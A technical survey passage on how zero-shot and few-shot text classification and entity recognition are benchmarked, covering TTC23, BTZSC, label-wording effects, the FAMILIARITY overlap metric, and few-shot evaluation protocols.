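Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Topical Text Classification with LLMs*, assembled TTC23, a broader test made up of 23 English datasets covering news, banking, law, medicine and requests to chatbots, with up to 150 categories each. They first cleaned up category names such as "alt.atheism", which became "atheism", and "find_phone", which became "finding a phone". They also dropped a category called "general" because the name carries no meaning. These changes are reasonable for a test of models, but they make the test easier than the raw datasets would be.

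They then divided the datasets into three groups, trained models on two groups and tested them on the third. Before this training, DeBERTa-large, an entailment model with 435 million weights, had a macro F1 of 54.4 on the 18 datasets with one correct category per text. Training on the other groups' topic datasets raised this to 64.0. The score of Flan-T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion weights, rose less, from 64.8 to 67.3 on the 14 datasets that had not been part of its original training.

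In that design, one banking dataset could be in the training group and another in the test group. When the researchers regrouped the datasets so that no domain appeared in both groups, DeBERTa's score fell from 64.0 to 61.8. That is still more than 7 points above the untrained version, so most of the benefit came from learning to match texts with topic names in general.

Some category names recur across datasets ("Greeting" is in two chatbot datasets), although Gretz and colleagues describe the test categories as never seen before. They checked whether models did better on categories whose names resembled a training category and found almost no correlation (−0.03). The calculation pools categories from very different datasets, so it could miss an effect within any one of them.

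In Gretz and colleagues' speed tests, an embedding model processed about 119,000 characters a second, DeBERTa 22,000 and Flan-T5-XXL 8,000. Flan-T5-XXL was faster than DeBERTa only on a contract dataset with long texts and 99 categories, because DeBERTa rereads each text for every category. Gretz and colleagues consider even their best classification score too low for most practical uses and expect users would still have to label some data.

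### BTZSC

TTC23 covers only topics and includes no rerankers. BTZSC, published in March 2026, has 22 datasets: 11 that Aarab groups under topic, 6 for sentiment, 3 for intent and 2 for emotion. The texts range from voice commands of about eight tokens (words or pieces of words) to film reviews of nearly 300, and the number of categories ranges from 2 to 77. Aarab ran 38 models on all the datasets: 11 entailment models, 11 embedding models, 6 rerankers, 7 prompted language models and 3 pretrained networks not trained to match texts to categories.

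The benchmark's rules forbid using labelled examples from its 22 datasets to train a model, tune its settings or choose between versions. Aarab also avoided models whose documentation lists these datasets as labelled training data, although the texts may have been in the models' pretraining data. The main score is macro F1, computed for each dataset and then averaged with equal weight.

The table shows the best model of each kind, along with a larger embedding model and plain BERT for comparison. The last column is a different average that gives the four tasks equal weight.

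| Model | Kind | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Mean of 22 datasets | Mean of 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | reranker | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion weights | language model | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GTE-large | embedding | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | entailment | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
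| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | embedding | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| BERT-large | no matching training | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The reranker ranks first whether the average weights datasets or the four tasks equally. The language model ranks second when datasets count equally, because half of them are topic datasets, and topic is its best task relative to the others. When the tasks count equally, Qwen3-Embedding-8B passes it.

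Increasing the Qwen3 reranker from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights raised its score from 0.61 to 0.72, but the same increase raised the Qwen3 embedding model's score only from 0.58 to 0.59. GTE-large has about 434 million weights and takes much less compute to run than the top two models, so Aarab recommends embedding models where speed matters.

### Why scores vary so much between datasets

Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 0.98 on Yelp reviews and 0.33 on Manifesto, a set of sentences from party manifestos sorted into 56 policy categories. The number of categories explains part of the gap, but the same model scored 0.69 on Banking77, which has 77 categories of customer request. Bank customers mostly ask for one specific thing, whereas a sentence from a manifesto can plausibly belong to several policy areas.

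The worst results come from datasets with only two categories, one of them rare. In one, the model must decide whether a post is sexist, and about 8% of the posts appear to be. A program that always answers "yes" would get 8% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.07. E5-Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.08 on both measures, so it must have labeled nearly every post sexist. If the sentences describing the two categories differ by little more than a "not", their embeddings are probably almost the same, and a slight bias towards one decides nearly every case.

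Seven of the eleven "topic" datasets have two categories like this and are not about topics in the usual sense. Six involve insults, threats, sexism and other offensive language. The seventh, TrueTeacher, tests whether a summary agrees with its article. Nearly all the models did little better than guessing on it, including Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which got 52% right.

Mistral-Nemo's lead in the "topic" group comes from recognising offensive language, where it helps to read the text and both options together. On the four datasets that are about subject matter (news, Yahoo questions, presidential speeches and manifestos), it averages 0.53, the same as GTE-large and less than E5-Mistral's 0.58. On the other seven it averages 0.78, against 0.55 for GTE-large and 0.31 for E5-Mistral.

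Every model has trouble classifying emotion, and the number of categories is not the reason. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 0.49 on a dataset with six emotions and 0.48 on one with 32. Often the text doesn't name the feeling. In an example from Yin and colleagues, "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", the correct label is fear. A model has to infer the feeling from the situation, and a reader could reasonably choose sadness or anger instead.

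Scores of about 0.9 may overstate how well models classify sentiment, because five of the six datasets have only positive and negative reviews. The sixth, a set of phrases from financial news, also includes neutral ones. GTE-large scored 0.49 on it and at least 0.87 on each of the others, which fits the trouble that the neutral category caused in BOSS. But Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored 0.82 on the financial phrases.

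Some of the spread reflects the test format. On Banking77, Qwen3-8B scored 0.39 as a prompted language model, while the reranker and embedding models of the same family and size scored 0.69 and 0.71. The prompted model had to choose between 77 options, each marked by a single character, and there are only 52 upper- and lower-case letters. It may have interpreted the requests well enough but mixed up the options. The other two models also had extra training in matching texts, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-Nemo scored 0.95 on IMDb film reviews but only 0.54 on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where other strong models scored above 0.8, and such an isolated failure suggests a problem with the prompt.

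### What the ranking leaves open

Aarab tested models only up to 12 billion weights because the study was meant for fast, cheap systems. It therefore leaves out frontier language models, and its results are weak evidence about how they would perform. Aarab reports that language models' scores rise steeply between 3 and 8 billion weights, but most of that rise is a difference between model families. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights scored 0.43, and Qwen3 with 4 billion scored 0.65. Doubling Qwen3 to 8 billion added only 0.01.

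All the datasets are public and in English. Aarab took the sentences describing the categories from a 2023 project on entailment classifiers and used the same ones for every model, without tuning. An example is "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The comparison is fair in that nobody improved the wording for a particular model. But a person wrote each sentence knowing what the dataset contained, and the benchmark has only one wording per category. Other wordings might have changed how the models ranked.

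### How much the wording matters

Prompted language models can be very sensitive to which near-synonyms are used as category names. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) studied stance detection, in which a model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. They changed only the names of the options, for example from "agree" and "disagree" to "support" and "oppose", and tried many such sets on nine datasets with three models of 3 to 8 billion weights.

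Scores with the best and worst category names differed by more than 0.1 for every model and dataset, and by more than 0.2 on over half of the datasets. On one dataset, Flan-T5-XL scored 0.47 with the original "favour, against, neither" and 0.71 with "accept, reject, neutral". With "support, deny, neither", it answered "support" almost every time. The order of the options made little difference on average, but reordering a good set sometimes lowered the score by more than 0.2. Longer names such as "agree with the claim" rarely helped.

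The gap between the best and worst sets of names grows with the number of sets tried, and some of these synonyms were odd choices. But the original names were not especially good either. Llama 3 scored lower with them than with the average set on six of the nine datasets.

Finding the best names this way takes labelled data, which a zero-shot user doesn't have. Li, Zhao and Scarton noticed that good names tend to produce fewer extreme values among the model's internal activations. They chose names by this pattern, using 100 unlabelled texts, and in the best case the score rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

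Organisations often can't choose how their categories are worded, because their departments and codes already have names. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder*, tested how category names affect a small network that scores each category separately. The network sorted the same 1,000 Russian voice-assistant requests into 18 categories under different sets of names. The older release had trained on few variants of each name, while the newer one had trained on more, including English words spelled in Russian letters.

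| Names for the 18 categories | Example | Older release, 5 options | Newer release, 5 options | Newer release, 18 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian words | "alarm" | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.892 |
| Descriptive sentences | a sentence per category | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.878 |
| Department names | "weather service" | 0.835 | 0.869 | 0.733 |
| English-derived jargon | English "weather" in Russian letters | 0.633 | 0.855 | 0.640 |
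| Office slang | "forecaster" | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.476 |
| Three-letter abbreviations | first letters of "alarm" | 0.403 | 0.379 | not tested |
| Opaque codes | letters with no stated meaning | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.146 |

Random guessing scores 0.20 with five options and 0.056 with eighteen. Both releases had trained on these 18 categories under their ordinary names, so 0.96 is a score on seen categories, and the drop from 0.96 is due to the names alone. Training on varied names helped with unfamiliar words but not with abbreviations or codes. It could hardly have helped with codes, since nothing in a code connects it to the requests.

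Part of the difficulty is again that the models favour particular categories. On a set of 1,000 news headlines that neither release had been trained on, the newer release labelled 318 headlines "politics", although only 166 were political. Beskorovainyi used half of the headlines to fit a constant for each category, which he added to that category's score. Accuracy on the other half rose from 0.57 to 0.64. The 0.64 is a supervised result, because the fitting used 500 labelled headlines.

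Replacing category names with fuller explanations has had mixed results. When Yin and colleagues used dictionary definitions instead of names, so that "sports" became a phrase about physical exertion and competition, their combined model's accuracy on topics fell from 48.4% to 26.0%. Training on descriptions works better. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) reports that fine-tuning RoBERTa on short descriptions of the categories, with no text from the test datasets, raised accuracy by about 17% on average. After this training, results also varied less across the 14 prompt patterns used in every test.

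### Classification scores in MTEB

Category names don't affect classification scores in MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), the best-known test of embedding models. For each classification dataset, the evaluator embeds labelled training texts, fits a simple classifier called a linear probe to the embeddings, and uses the probe to label the test texts. The embedding model's weights stay fixed, and the probe learns each category from examples without using its name. Replacing every name with an opaque code would therefore leave the score unchanged, whereas the same change brought the accuracy of Beskorovainyi's model close to chance.

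A high MTEB classification score therefore means that texts from different categories have distinguishable embeddings. Zero-shot classification also requires each text's embedding to be closer to its own category's name than to any other, which MTEB's probe doesn't test. Banking77 is in both benchmarks, but a model's two scores on it are not comparable.

To check whether BTZSC's ranking depends on its choice of datasets, Aarab ran the same models, without labels or probes, on eight English classification datasets from MTEB. Qwen3-Reranker-8B again ranked first, with a score of 0.71. Kendall's τ between the two benchmarks, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69, meaning that roughly 85% of model pairs were in the same order. Some of this agreement is due to overlap, because three of the eight datasets are also in BTZSC.

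Embedding models averaged 0.63 on the MTEB datasets and 0.57 on BTZSC. Aarab attributes the difference to MTEB's easier topic datasets and its lack of emotion classification. Among the 11 embedding models, τ between the two benchmarks was only 0.31, so about a third of model pairs ranked in the opposite order. A lead of a few points on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one embedding model will beat another on a new dataset.

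## Recognising new entity types, and measuring how new they are

A text classifier picks a category for a whole text, whereas a named-entity recogniser also has to find the words that belong to each category. From "Ravi Shankar played the sitar at Monterey in 1967", a music archive might want "Ravi Shankar" as a musical artist, "sitar" as a musical instrument and "Monterey" as a location. As in slot filling, an answer counts as correct for F1 only if its words and type are both exactly right. Answering "the sitar" therefore counts as two errors, one for the wrong answer and one for missing "sitar".

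*NERetrieve* (2023) defines zero-shot recognition as identifying entity types that the system did not see in training, from their names or descriptions. Aly, Vlachos and McDonald presented the first method for this in 2021, in *Leveraging type descriptions for zero-shot named entity recognition and classification*. They also identified a difficulty specific to the task: "not an entity" has no fixed meaning. If annotators mark only people, places and organisations in the training data, they leave "sitar" unmarked, and the model learns to ignore musical instruments, even though it may later be tested on them.

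Researchers usually train a model on one collection of entity types and then test it on CrossNER and two MIT datasets. CrossNER contains encyclopedia sentences from five domains (AI, literature, music, politics and science), with 9 to 17 entity types in each, such as "programming language" and "enzyme". The MIT datasets contain search queries about films and restaurants, with 12 and 8 types respectively.

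### How GLiNER and GoLLIE take in a new type

*GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) treats entity recognition as matching spans of text to type names. Its input is a list of type names followed by the text. A pretrained encoder processes them together and produces an embedding for each type and each word. GLiNER then builds an embedding for every span of up to 12 words from the embeddings of the span's first and last words. The score of a span for a type is 1 / (1 + exp(−s·q)), where s is the span's embedding and q is the type's. If the dot product s·q is 2 for "Ravi Shankar" and "musical artist" and −1 for "Ravi Shankar" and "location", the scores are 0.88 and 0.27. GLiNER keeps spans that score above 0.5 and, where two overlap, keeps only the one with the higher score.

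GLiNER was trained on Pile-NER, a dataset generated with ChatGPT. The dataset's developers gave ChatGPT 50,000 passages of varied text and asked it to list every entity and its type, without giving it a set of types to choose from. After filtering, they had 240,000 entities of about 13,000 types. The largest GLiNER model, with only 0.3 billion weights, averaged an F1 of 60.9 on the seven test sets, compared with 47.5 for ChatGPT with a prompt.

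*GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) gives its model much more information about each entity type. The researchers fine-tuned Code-LLaMA, a language model for programming, on 12 datasets, mostly of news and biomedical text. They wrote each entity type as a Python class containing an annotation guideline, such as "Person name that is not a writer", and a few typical examples. The model outputs a list of Python objects, each holding a type and the words that belong to it. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the class names with placeholders to force the model to use the guidelines.

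Across all the zero-shot tests, some of them on events, the 7-billion-parameter GoLLIE averaged an F1 of 55.3, compared with 42.3 for the same model trained without guidelines. The benefit was largest for ambiguous type names. In the film queries, F1 rose from 0 to 76.4 on "trailer", but only from 0.4 to 5.1 on "plot", which the annotators had used for anything from vampires to British films.

Some of this help comes from labelled data. Where a dataset had no published guidelines, Sainz and colleagues had experts write them from its development data, and they took some of the typical examples from its training data. Removing the examples lowered the average from 55.3 to 49.9. A user with a really new type would have to supply the guidelines and the examples, though a handful of examples takes far less work than annotating a dataset.

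### How many of the test types are new

Sainz and colleagues split their test labels into those that also occurred in GoLLIE's training data and those that did not. "Country" counts as seen, for instance, because the training data had a similar label for geopolitical entities. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6 on seen labels and 47.5 on unseen ones, compared with 41.2 and 31.6 without guidelines. The 34-billion-parameter model averaged 54.7 and 51.4. Guidelines and size both seem to narrow the gap between seen and unseen labels.

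However, a single dataset accounts for the smaller GoLLIE model's whole gap between seen and unseen types. On WikiEvents entities, the model scored 81.5 on seen types and 0 on unseen ones, such as "body part" and "side of conflict". Across the other ten tests with both seen and unseen types, it averaged 52.0 and 52.1 respectively.

*Show Less, Instruct More* (Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues, 2024) counts how many entity types in the seven usual test sets also occur in each model's training data. The table shows these counts, which exclude the "miscellaneous" label, beside the smaller GoLLIE's scores.

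| Test set | Types | Also in Pile-NER | Also in GoLLIE's training data | GoLLIE, seen types | GoLLIE, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 13 | 13 | 5 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| Literature | 11 | 10 | 5 | 54.6 | 67.4 |
| Music | 12 | 12 | 5 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| Politics | 8 | 8 | 6 | 64.0 | 31.9 |
| Science | 16 | 16 | 7 | 52.7 | 58.8 |
| Movie | 12 | 10 | 1 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| Restaurant | 8 | 8 | 3 | 33.2 | 49.9 |

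The test sets contain 55 distinct entity types, since several share types such as "person". Of these, 52 (95%) occur in Pile-NER and 12 (22%) in GoLLIE's training data. GLiNER's score of 60.9 therefore measures transfer to new kinds of text, with almost no new entity types.

GoLLIE did better on unseen types than on seen ones in six of the seven sets, partly because the seen group includes "miscellaneous", on which it scored 5.2 in the AI set. Seen names can also have a new meaning, as with the slots that MultiWOZ's domains share. In CrossNER, "person" excludes anyone who fits a narrower type, so a novelist is labelled only "writer". Politics is the exception because GoLLIE had learned from its training data, largely news, to label political parties as organisations, and it kept doing so even with a guideline that described a party.

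To see what happens with fewer shared types, Zamai and colleagues cut Pile-NER to 391 types, only four of which, including "person" and "location", also occur in the tests. They then trained SLIMER, GNER and GoLLIE's method on these types, starting each from the same 7-billion-weight language model. SLIMER, their own method, gets a definition and guidelines for one type at a time, while GNER copies out the text and labels every word. The published GNER, trained on all of Pile-NER, had averaged 66.1 on the seven test sets. The retrained GNER averaged 48.2, GoLLIE's method 53.2 and SLIMER 54.0. The retrained GNER also had far fewer examples to learn from, so its 18-point drop is not due to reduced label overlap alone.

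They also tested on BUSTER, a set of financial documents with types such as "selling company" that none of the models had trained on. The published models did badly, with 23.6 for the same GNER, 26.6 for GLiNER and 27.7 for GoLLIE, while SLIMER scored 45.3. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one on the usual sets. However, BUSTER's documents are long and GNER can handle only 150 words at a time, so unfamiliar types are not the only reason for its low score. SLIMER's guidelines also relied on labels, since GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing three annotated examples of each type from the test dataset.

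### Measuring familiarity by degree

If novelty is measured by counting the type names that training and test data share, "corporation" counts as new even to a model trained on thousands of examples of "organisation". A type with one training example also counts the same as a type with 100,000. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *FAMILIARITY*, proposed a score that accounts for both the similarity between types and their frequency in training.

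Golde and colleagues first measured the problem on five large training sets. NERetrieve and LitSet take their labels automatically from knowledge bases, GPT-3.5 annotated NuNER and Pile-NER, and AskNews consists of news articles with machine-made labels. Four of the five contain more than 80% of the test types, while NERetrieve, with only about 500 types, contains far fewer. They trained a GLiNER model on each set with three random seeds, for 60,000 steps each, and tested them all on the usual seven benchmarks. The exception was the AskNews model, which they made by training the NuNER model further, as the original developers had.

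The models did better on test types that occurred in their training data than on new ones, except that LitSet's model did worse on shared types with fewer than 100 mentions. F1 on the shared types rose by 0.04 to 0.08 for every tenfold increase in mentions, with no sign of levelling off.

The Familiarity of a test type takes five steps to compute:

1. Embed the name of the test type and the names of all the training types with a sentence-embedding model.
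2. Take the cosine similarity between the test type and each training type, and replace negative values with 0.
3. Repeat each similarity as many times as the training type has mentions in the training data.
4. Sort the resulting list from highest to lowest and keep the top K values, where K is 1,000.
5. Average these values, giving the value at position k a weight of 1/k.

If sₖ is the value at position k, the result is

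Familiarity = (Σₖ sₖ / k) / (Σₖ 1/k), with k running from 1 to K.

The score for a whole test is the plain average over its types.

Suppose K is 3 and the test type is "musician". The training data contain "singer", with a similarity of 0.9 and two mentions, and "river", with a similarity of 0.3 and one mention. The sorted list of similarities is 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, and Familiarity is (0.9 + 0.9/2 + 0.3/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 1.45 / 1.83 = 0.79. If "singer" instead has one mention and "river" has two, the list is 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and Familiarity is 1.15 / 1.83 = 0.63.

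With K at 1,000, the first 100 positions carry about 69% of the weight. A test type whose exact name has 100 mentions in training therefore scores at least 0.69. With 1,000 mentions it scores 1, and more mentions don't raise the score, although F1 in the same study kept rising with them.

| Training set | Entity types | Familiarity | F1 | Correlation between the two, by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
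| NERetrieve | 500 | 0.563 | 0.287 | 0.52 |
| LitSet | 242,900 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.34 |
| NuNER | 192,100 | 0.893 | 0.551 | 0.30 |
| Pile-NER | 12,600 | 0.887 | 0.568 | 0.31 |
| AskNews | 12,600 | 0.899 | 0.585 | 0.46 |

With the same model design, F1 doubles from the least to the most familiar training set. A researcher who introduced a new recogniser together with a new training set could easily credit the recogniser with a gain of this size. LitSet has the most types and a high overlap but scores well below the three best sets, so counting names is not enough.

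But there are only five training sets, and they differ in more than their entity types. Pile-NER has about 20 marked entities per passage, while LitSet has fewer than one per sentence, and Golde and colleagues describe LitSet's annotation as sparse. The low F1 of models trained on LitSet may reflect poor labels as much as unfamiliar types.

### Training sets made harder on purpose

A fairer comparison uses one training set and changes only which entity types are labelled. Golde and colleagues ranked the types in NuNER and Pile-NER by how close they were to the test types. They kept only the labels from one small slice of the ranking at a time, and trained a new model on each slice for 10,000 steps.

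They ranked the training types by their highest similarity to any test type and, separately, by entropy, which measures how evenly a type's similarities spread over the test types. "Singer" has low entropy if it is close to "musical artist" and far from every other test type, while a type about equally close to all of them has high entropy. The researchers call label shift low for slices from the most relevant end of a ranking and high for slices from the least relevant end.

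| Training set and ranking | F1, low shift | F1, medium shift | F1, high shift | Familiarity, low shift | Familiarity, medium shift | Familiarity, high shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuNER, entropy | 45.8 | 33.6 | 28.0 | 0.806 | 0.630 | 0.530 |
| NuNER, highest similarity | 42.5 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 0.865 | 0.637 | 0.364 |
| Pile-NER, entropy | 45.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 | 0.880 | 0.534 | 0.596 |
| Pile-NER, highest similarity | 43.5 | 26.2 | 29.8 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.389 |

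On NuNER, F1 falls steadily as the types become less familiar, by 17.8 points with the entropy ranking. On Pile-NER, the least relevant slices have higher F1 than the middle ones. Familiarity explains this for the entropy ranking, because the slice meant to be hardest is the more familiar of the two, but not for the similarity ranking, where F1 is 3.6 points higher at a Familiarity of 0.389 than at 0.551. The slices may also differ in how much text and how many entities they retain, which would affect F1. The firmest result is the large difference between the most relevant slice and the rest, which appears in all four comparisons. The order of the less familiar slices is uncertain.

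### What a Familiarity score leaves out

Within each training set, a test type's Familiarity correlates only moderately with its F1 (0.30 to 0.52), so a linear fit accounts for 9% to 27% of the variation in F1. Familiarity is thus more useful for comparing whole training sets than for predicting the score on one new type.

One reason is that the score covers only the labelled training data. Every recogniser here starts from a pretrained model, which may already have learned that Google is a technology company. Two models with equal Familiarity scores can therefore differ greatly in what they learned in pretraining. The problem is greater for a prompted model, which has no labelled training set from which to calculate a score.

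The score also ignores the annotation rules, because it compares only the names of entity types. Sainz and colleagues point out that one well-known news dataset labels pronouns as persons and another does not, yet the similarity between "person" and "person" is 1. Nor does the score distinguish between two meanings of the same word. "Title" means a title of nobility in Pile-NER and the name of a film in the MIT queries. Conversely, the score may understate how much a model has learned about companies and charities from a broad training type such as "organisation".

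*NERdME* (2026), a dataset of research artefacts mentioned in code repositories, shows how much scores can depend on such conventions, even for an everyday type like conference names. On these names, a prompted language model got an F1 of 77.4 when partly correct spans counted and 47.6 when only exact ones did. Fine-tuned models scored 82.3 and 58.4. The researchers scored each type separately, so the drop comes from disagreement about where a name begins and ends, not from confusion between types.

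The values also depend on the embedding model. NERetrieve's Familiarity is 0.563 with the recommended model and 0.823 with plain BERT, which gives nearly every pair of names a high similarity. The ranking of the five training sets barely changes. Still, a Familiarity figure means little unless the researchers name the embedding model and K.

### Recognisers and tests of 2025 and 2026

Most newer systems still use the old test sets, with little control over entity types that appear in both training and test data. *GuideX* (2025) adds machine-generated data to GoLLIE's training sets and tests on CrossNER and MIT. *SAM-NER* (2026) trains on Pile-NER and on entity data from 33 information-extraction benchmarks, then tests on CrossNER. Zamai and colleagues found that Pile-NER alone contains all but one of CrossNER's types.

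Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) are more open about this in the most recent comparison, *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*. They present CALON, a recogniser with 0.6 billion weights, and run it and five others with the same scoring code. They state that every entity type in their 15 tests occurs by name in CALON's training data, and conclude that the tests measure transfer to new domains and annotation guidelines.

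| Recogniser | CrossNER average | MIT average | Known overlap with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALON | 67.8 | 62.3 | every type |
| GLiFormer | 67.6 | 59.6 | no count |
| GNER | 63.1 | 50.6 | 52 of 55 types |
| GLiNER2 | 62.4 | 53.0 | no count |
| GoLLIE | 52.7 | 38.2 | 12 of 55 types |
| InstructUIE | 48.5 | 66.9 | trained on both MIT sets |

The released version of InstructUIE had trained on the MIT datasets, so its lead there is not a zero-shot result. It scored 80.9 on the MIT restaurant dataset but at most 58.8 on any CrossNER domain. CALON's lead on CrossNER is slight, and it had a description of each entity type, whereas GLiFormer accepts only type names. With names alone, CALON averaged 66.2 and GLiFormer 67.6.

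The same recogniser can score very differently in two papers. GoLLIE averaged 60.5 on CrossNER in its developers' own tests and 52.7 here, where Wang and colleagues gave it descriptions but no typical examples. In the original experiments, removing the examples lowered scores by 5.4 points on average, so that choice alone could account for most of the difference. The 7.8-point difference is larger than the gap between most neighbouring systems in the table.

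Wang and colleagues also checked whether CALON does better on types with more mentions in its training data. They found almost no relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.04 and F1 scores of 58.8 for the rarest third of types and 61.3 for the most frequent. But the rarest third includes types with up to 13,400 mentions, and Familiarity reaches its maximum at 1,000. The check shows that CALON does not need enormous numbers of examples, but it gives little evidence of how CALON would handle a type with none.

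Cocchieri, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *ZERONER*, do control for overlap. They call the usual practice "soft" zero-shot and propose a "hard" version in which training, development and test data share no entity types. They train on 91,768 sentences that a Llama model annotated with 5,731 types. They exclude any type whose name matches or contains the name of a test type, and any whose description has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a test type's description. They test on the rarest types in a biomedical, a general and a legal dataset. ZeroNER, a BERT model that learns from type descriptions rather than type names, reached an F1 up to 16% higher than prompted language models of up to 8 billion weights.

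Their protocol removes exact repeats, but its 0.95 threshold is lenient. A training type with a similarity of 0.9 would stay in, even though it would be very familiar by Golde and colleagues' measure. Reporting a Familiarity score as well would show how much related material remains. The tests are also small, with three to five types each, so one easy or difficult type can shift the average considerably.

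*NER Retriever* (2025) also keeps all test types and their documents out of its training data, but its task is to find documents that mention any entity of a requested type. It reports R-Precision. If 50 documents are relevant, R-Precision is the share of the system's top 50 results that are relevant. Even when given the exact boundaries of every entity, the system scored only 0.34 to 0.37 on three datasets.

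Like "zero-shot", "strict" has no settled meaning. In *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025), "strict zero-shot" means that the system has no annotated data, only unlabelled text. The types in its examples are person, location and miscellaneous, which are among the most familiar entity types.

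## How few-shot results depend on the examples chosen

A few labelled examples from a new domain can raise a score greatly. In the slot-filling tests on SNIPS, adding 50 labelled requests to the training data nearly doubled the average F1. A different 50 requests would have given a different score, and the same 50 in a different order might have too. Researchers also often use many more labelled examples than the stated k to choose a prompt or a training setting.

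### Fixed training sets

Much few-shot work on intent detection uses BANKING77 or CLINC150. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released BANKING77, one of the datasets in BTZSC, in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. It has 13,083 queries from bank customers, and some of its 77 intents are easy to confuse, such as "failed top-up" and "reverted top-up". The researchers trained classifiers on 10 or 30 labelled queries per intent (770 or 2,310 in total). Five-shot training, with five queries per intent, would take 385, but a prompt with five examples in total would leave at least 72 intents without one.

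*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset covering 150 intents in ten domains. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Few-shot researchers use only a small part of the training queries. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) tests systems on all 150 intents and also on single domains with 15 intents each, such as banking. With five examples per intent, systems get 750 labelled queries for the full dataset and 75 for a single domain.

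CLINC150 also contains 1,200 queries that fit none of its intents, which a working assistant has to reject. BERT, trained on all the data, classified 96.9% of the ordinary queries correctly but recognised only 40.3% of those that fit no intent. Accuracy on the 150 intents alone does not reflect this weakness.

Casanueva and colleagues published the exact subsets they trained on, so later researchers can compare systems on identical examples. But results on these subsets all depend on a single draw of examples, which may suit one system better than another.

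### Episodes

The other common protocol uses many small training sets. In an N-way K-shot episode, researchers pick N categories, give the system K labelled examples of each (the support set) and score it on other items from the same categories (the query set). They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of episodes and average the scores.

The best-known episodes for entity recognition come from *Few-NERD* (2021), a collection of 188,200 Wikipedia sentences with 491,700 hand-labelled entities of 66 types in eight broad groups. According to *Unifying Token and Span Level Supervisions for Few-Shot Sequence Labeling* (2023), the public release has 20,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Each episode has 5 or 10 entity types, with 1–2 or 5–10 examples of each.

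The number of examples per type is given as a range because one sentence can mention several entities. If the sampler adds a sentence to get a fifth musician, the same sentence may bring in a sixth city. *PromptNER* (2023) notes that an exact K becomes harder to satisfy as sampling goes on, so the designers allowed up to 2K. A 5-way episode with 5 to 10 examples per type therefore contains 25 to 50 labelled entities.

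*Few-shot Named Entity Recognition with Entity-level Prototypical Network* (2022) describes the two ways Few-NERD holds out types. The Intra version trains on people, art, products and miscellaneous entities and tests on organisations and locations. The Inter version splits the 66 narrow types 60/20/20 between training, development and testing, so a system might train on some kinds of building and be tested on another. Inter's test types are probably much more familiar than Intra's, in the sense that Golde and colleagues measure. In both versions the system can learn from 20,000 labelled episodes, so "few-shot" refers only to the examples it gets of the new types.

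An average over 5,000 episodes gives a fairly precise measure of a learning method's accuracy, but a user has only one episode and no large query set. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) tested whether such a user could estimate a model's accuracy from the support set alone. They used image classifiers, mostly with five categories and five pictures of each. The best estimator was five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the examples in turn and tests a model trained on the rest. Even so, every combination of learning method and estimator had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10%. One estimator put a model's accuracy at 16.8% when it was really 69.5%. The problem comes from having only 25 labelled examples, so it is not specific to images.

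### Labels used to choose the prompt

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts, each containing the same five examples, tries them all on 1,000 labelled texts and reports the best score as a five-shot result. The model saw five examples, but the researcher used 1,005 labels to get the score. Someone with only five labelled texts can't repeat the procedure, and 1,005 would be enough to train a classifier. Validation sets in real datasets can also be larger than the few-shot training set. CLINC150's has 3,000 queries, twice as many as a 10-shot training set.

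*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this practice tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the k labelled examples and must use them for every decision. The paper's third category, multi-distribution few-shot learning, covers methods that also learn from many other labelled tasks, as systems trained on Few-NERD's episodes do.

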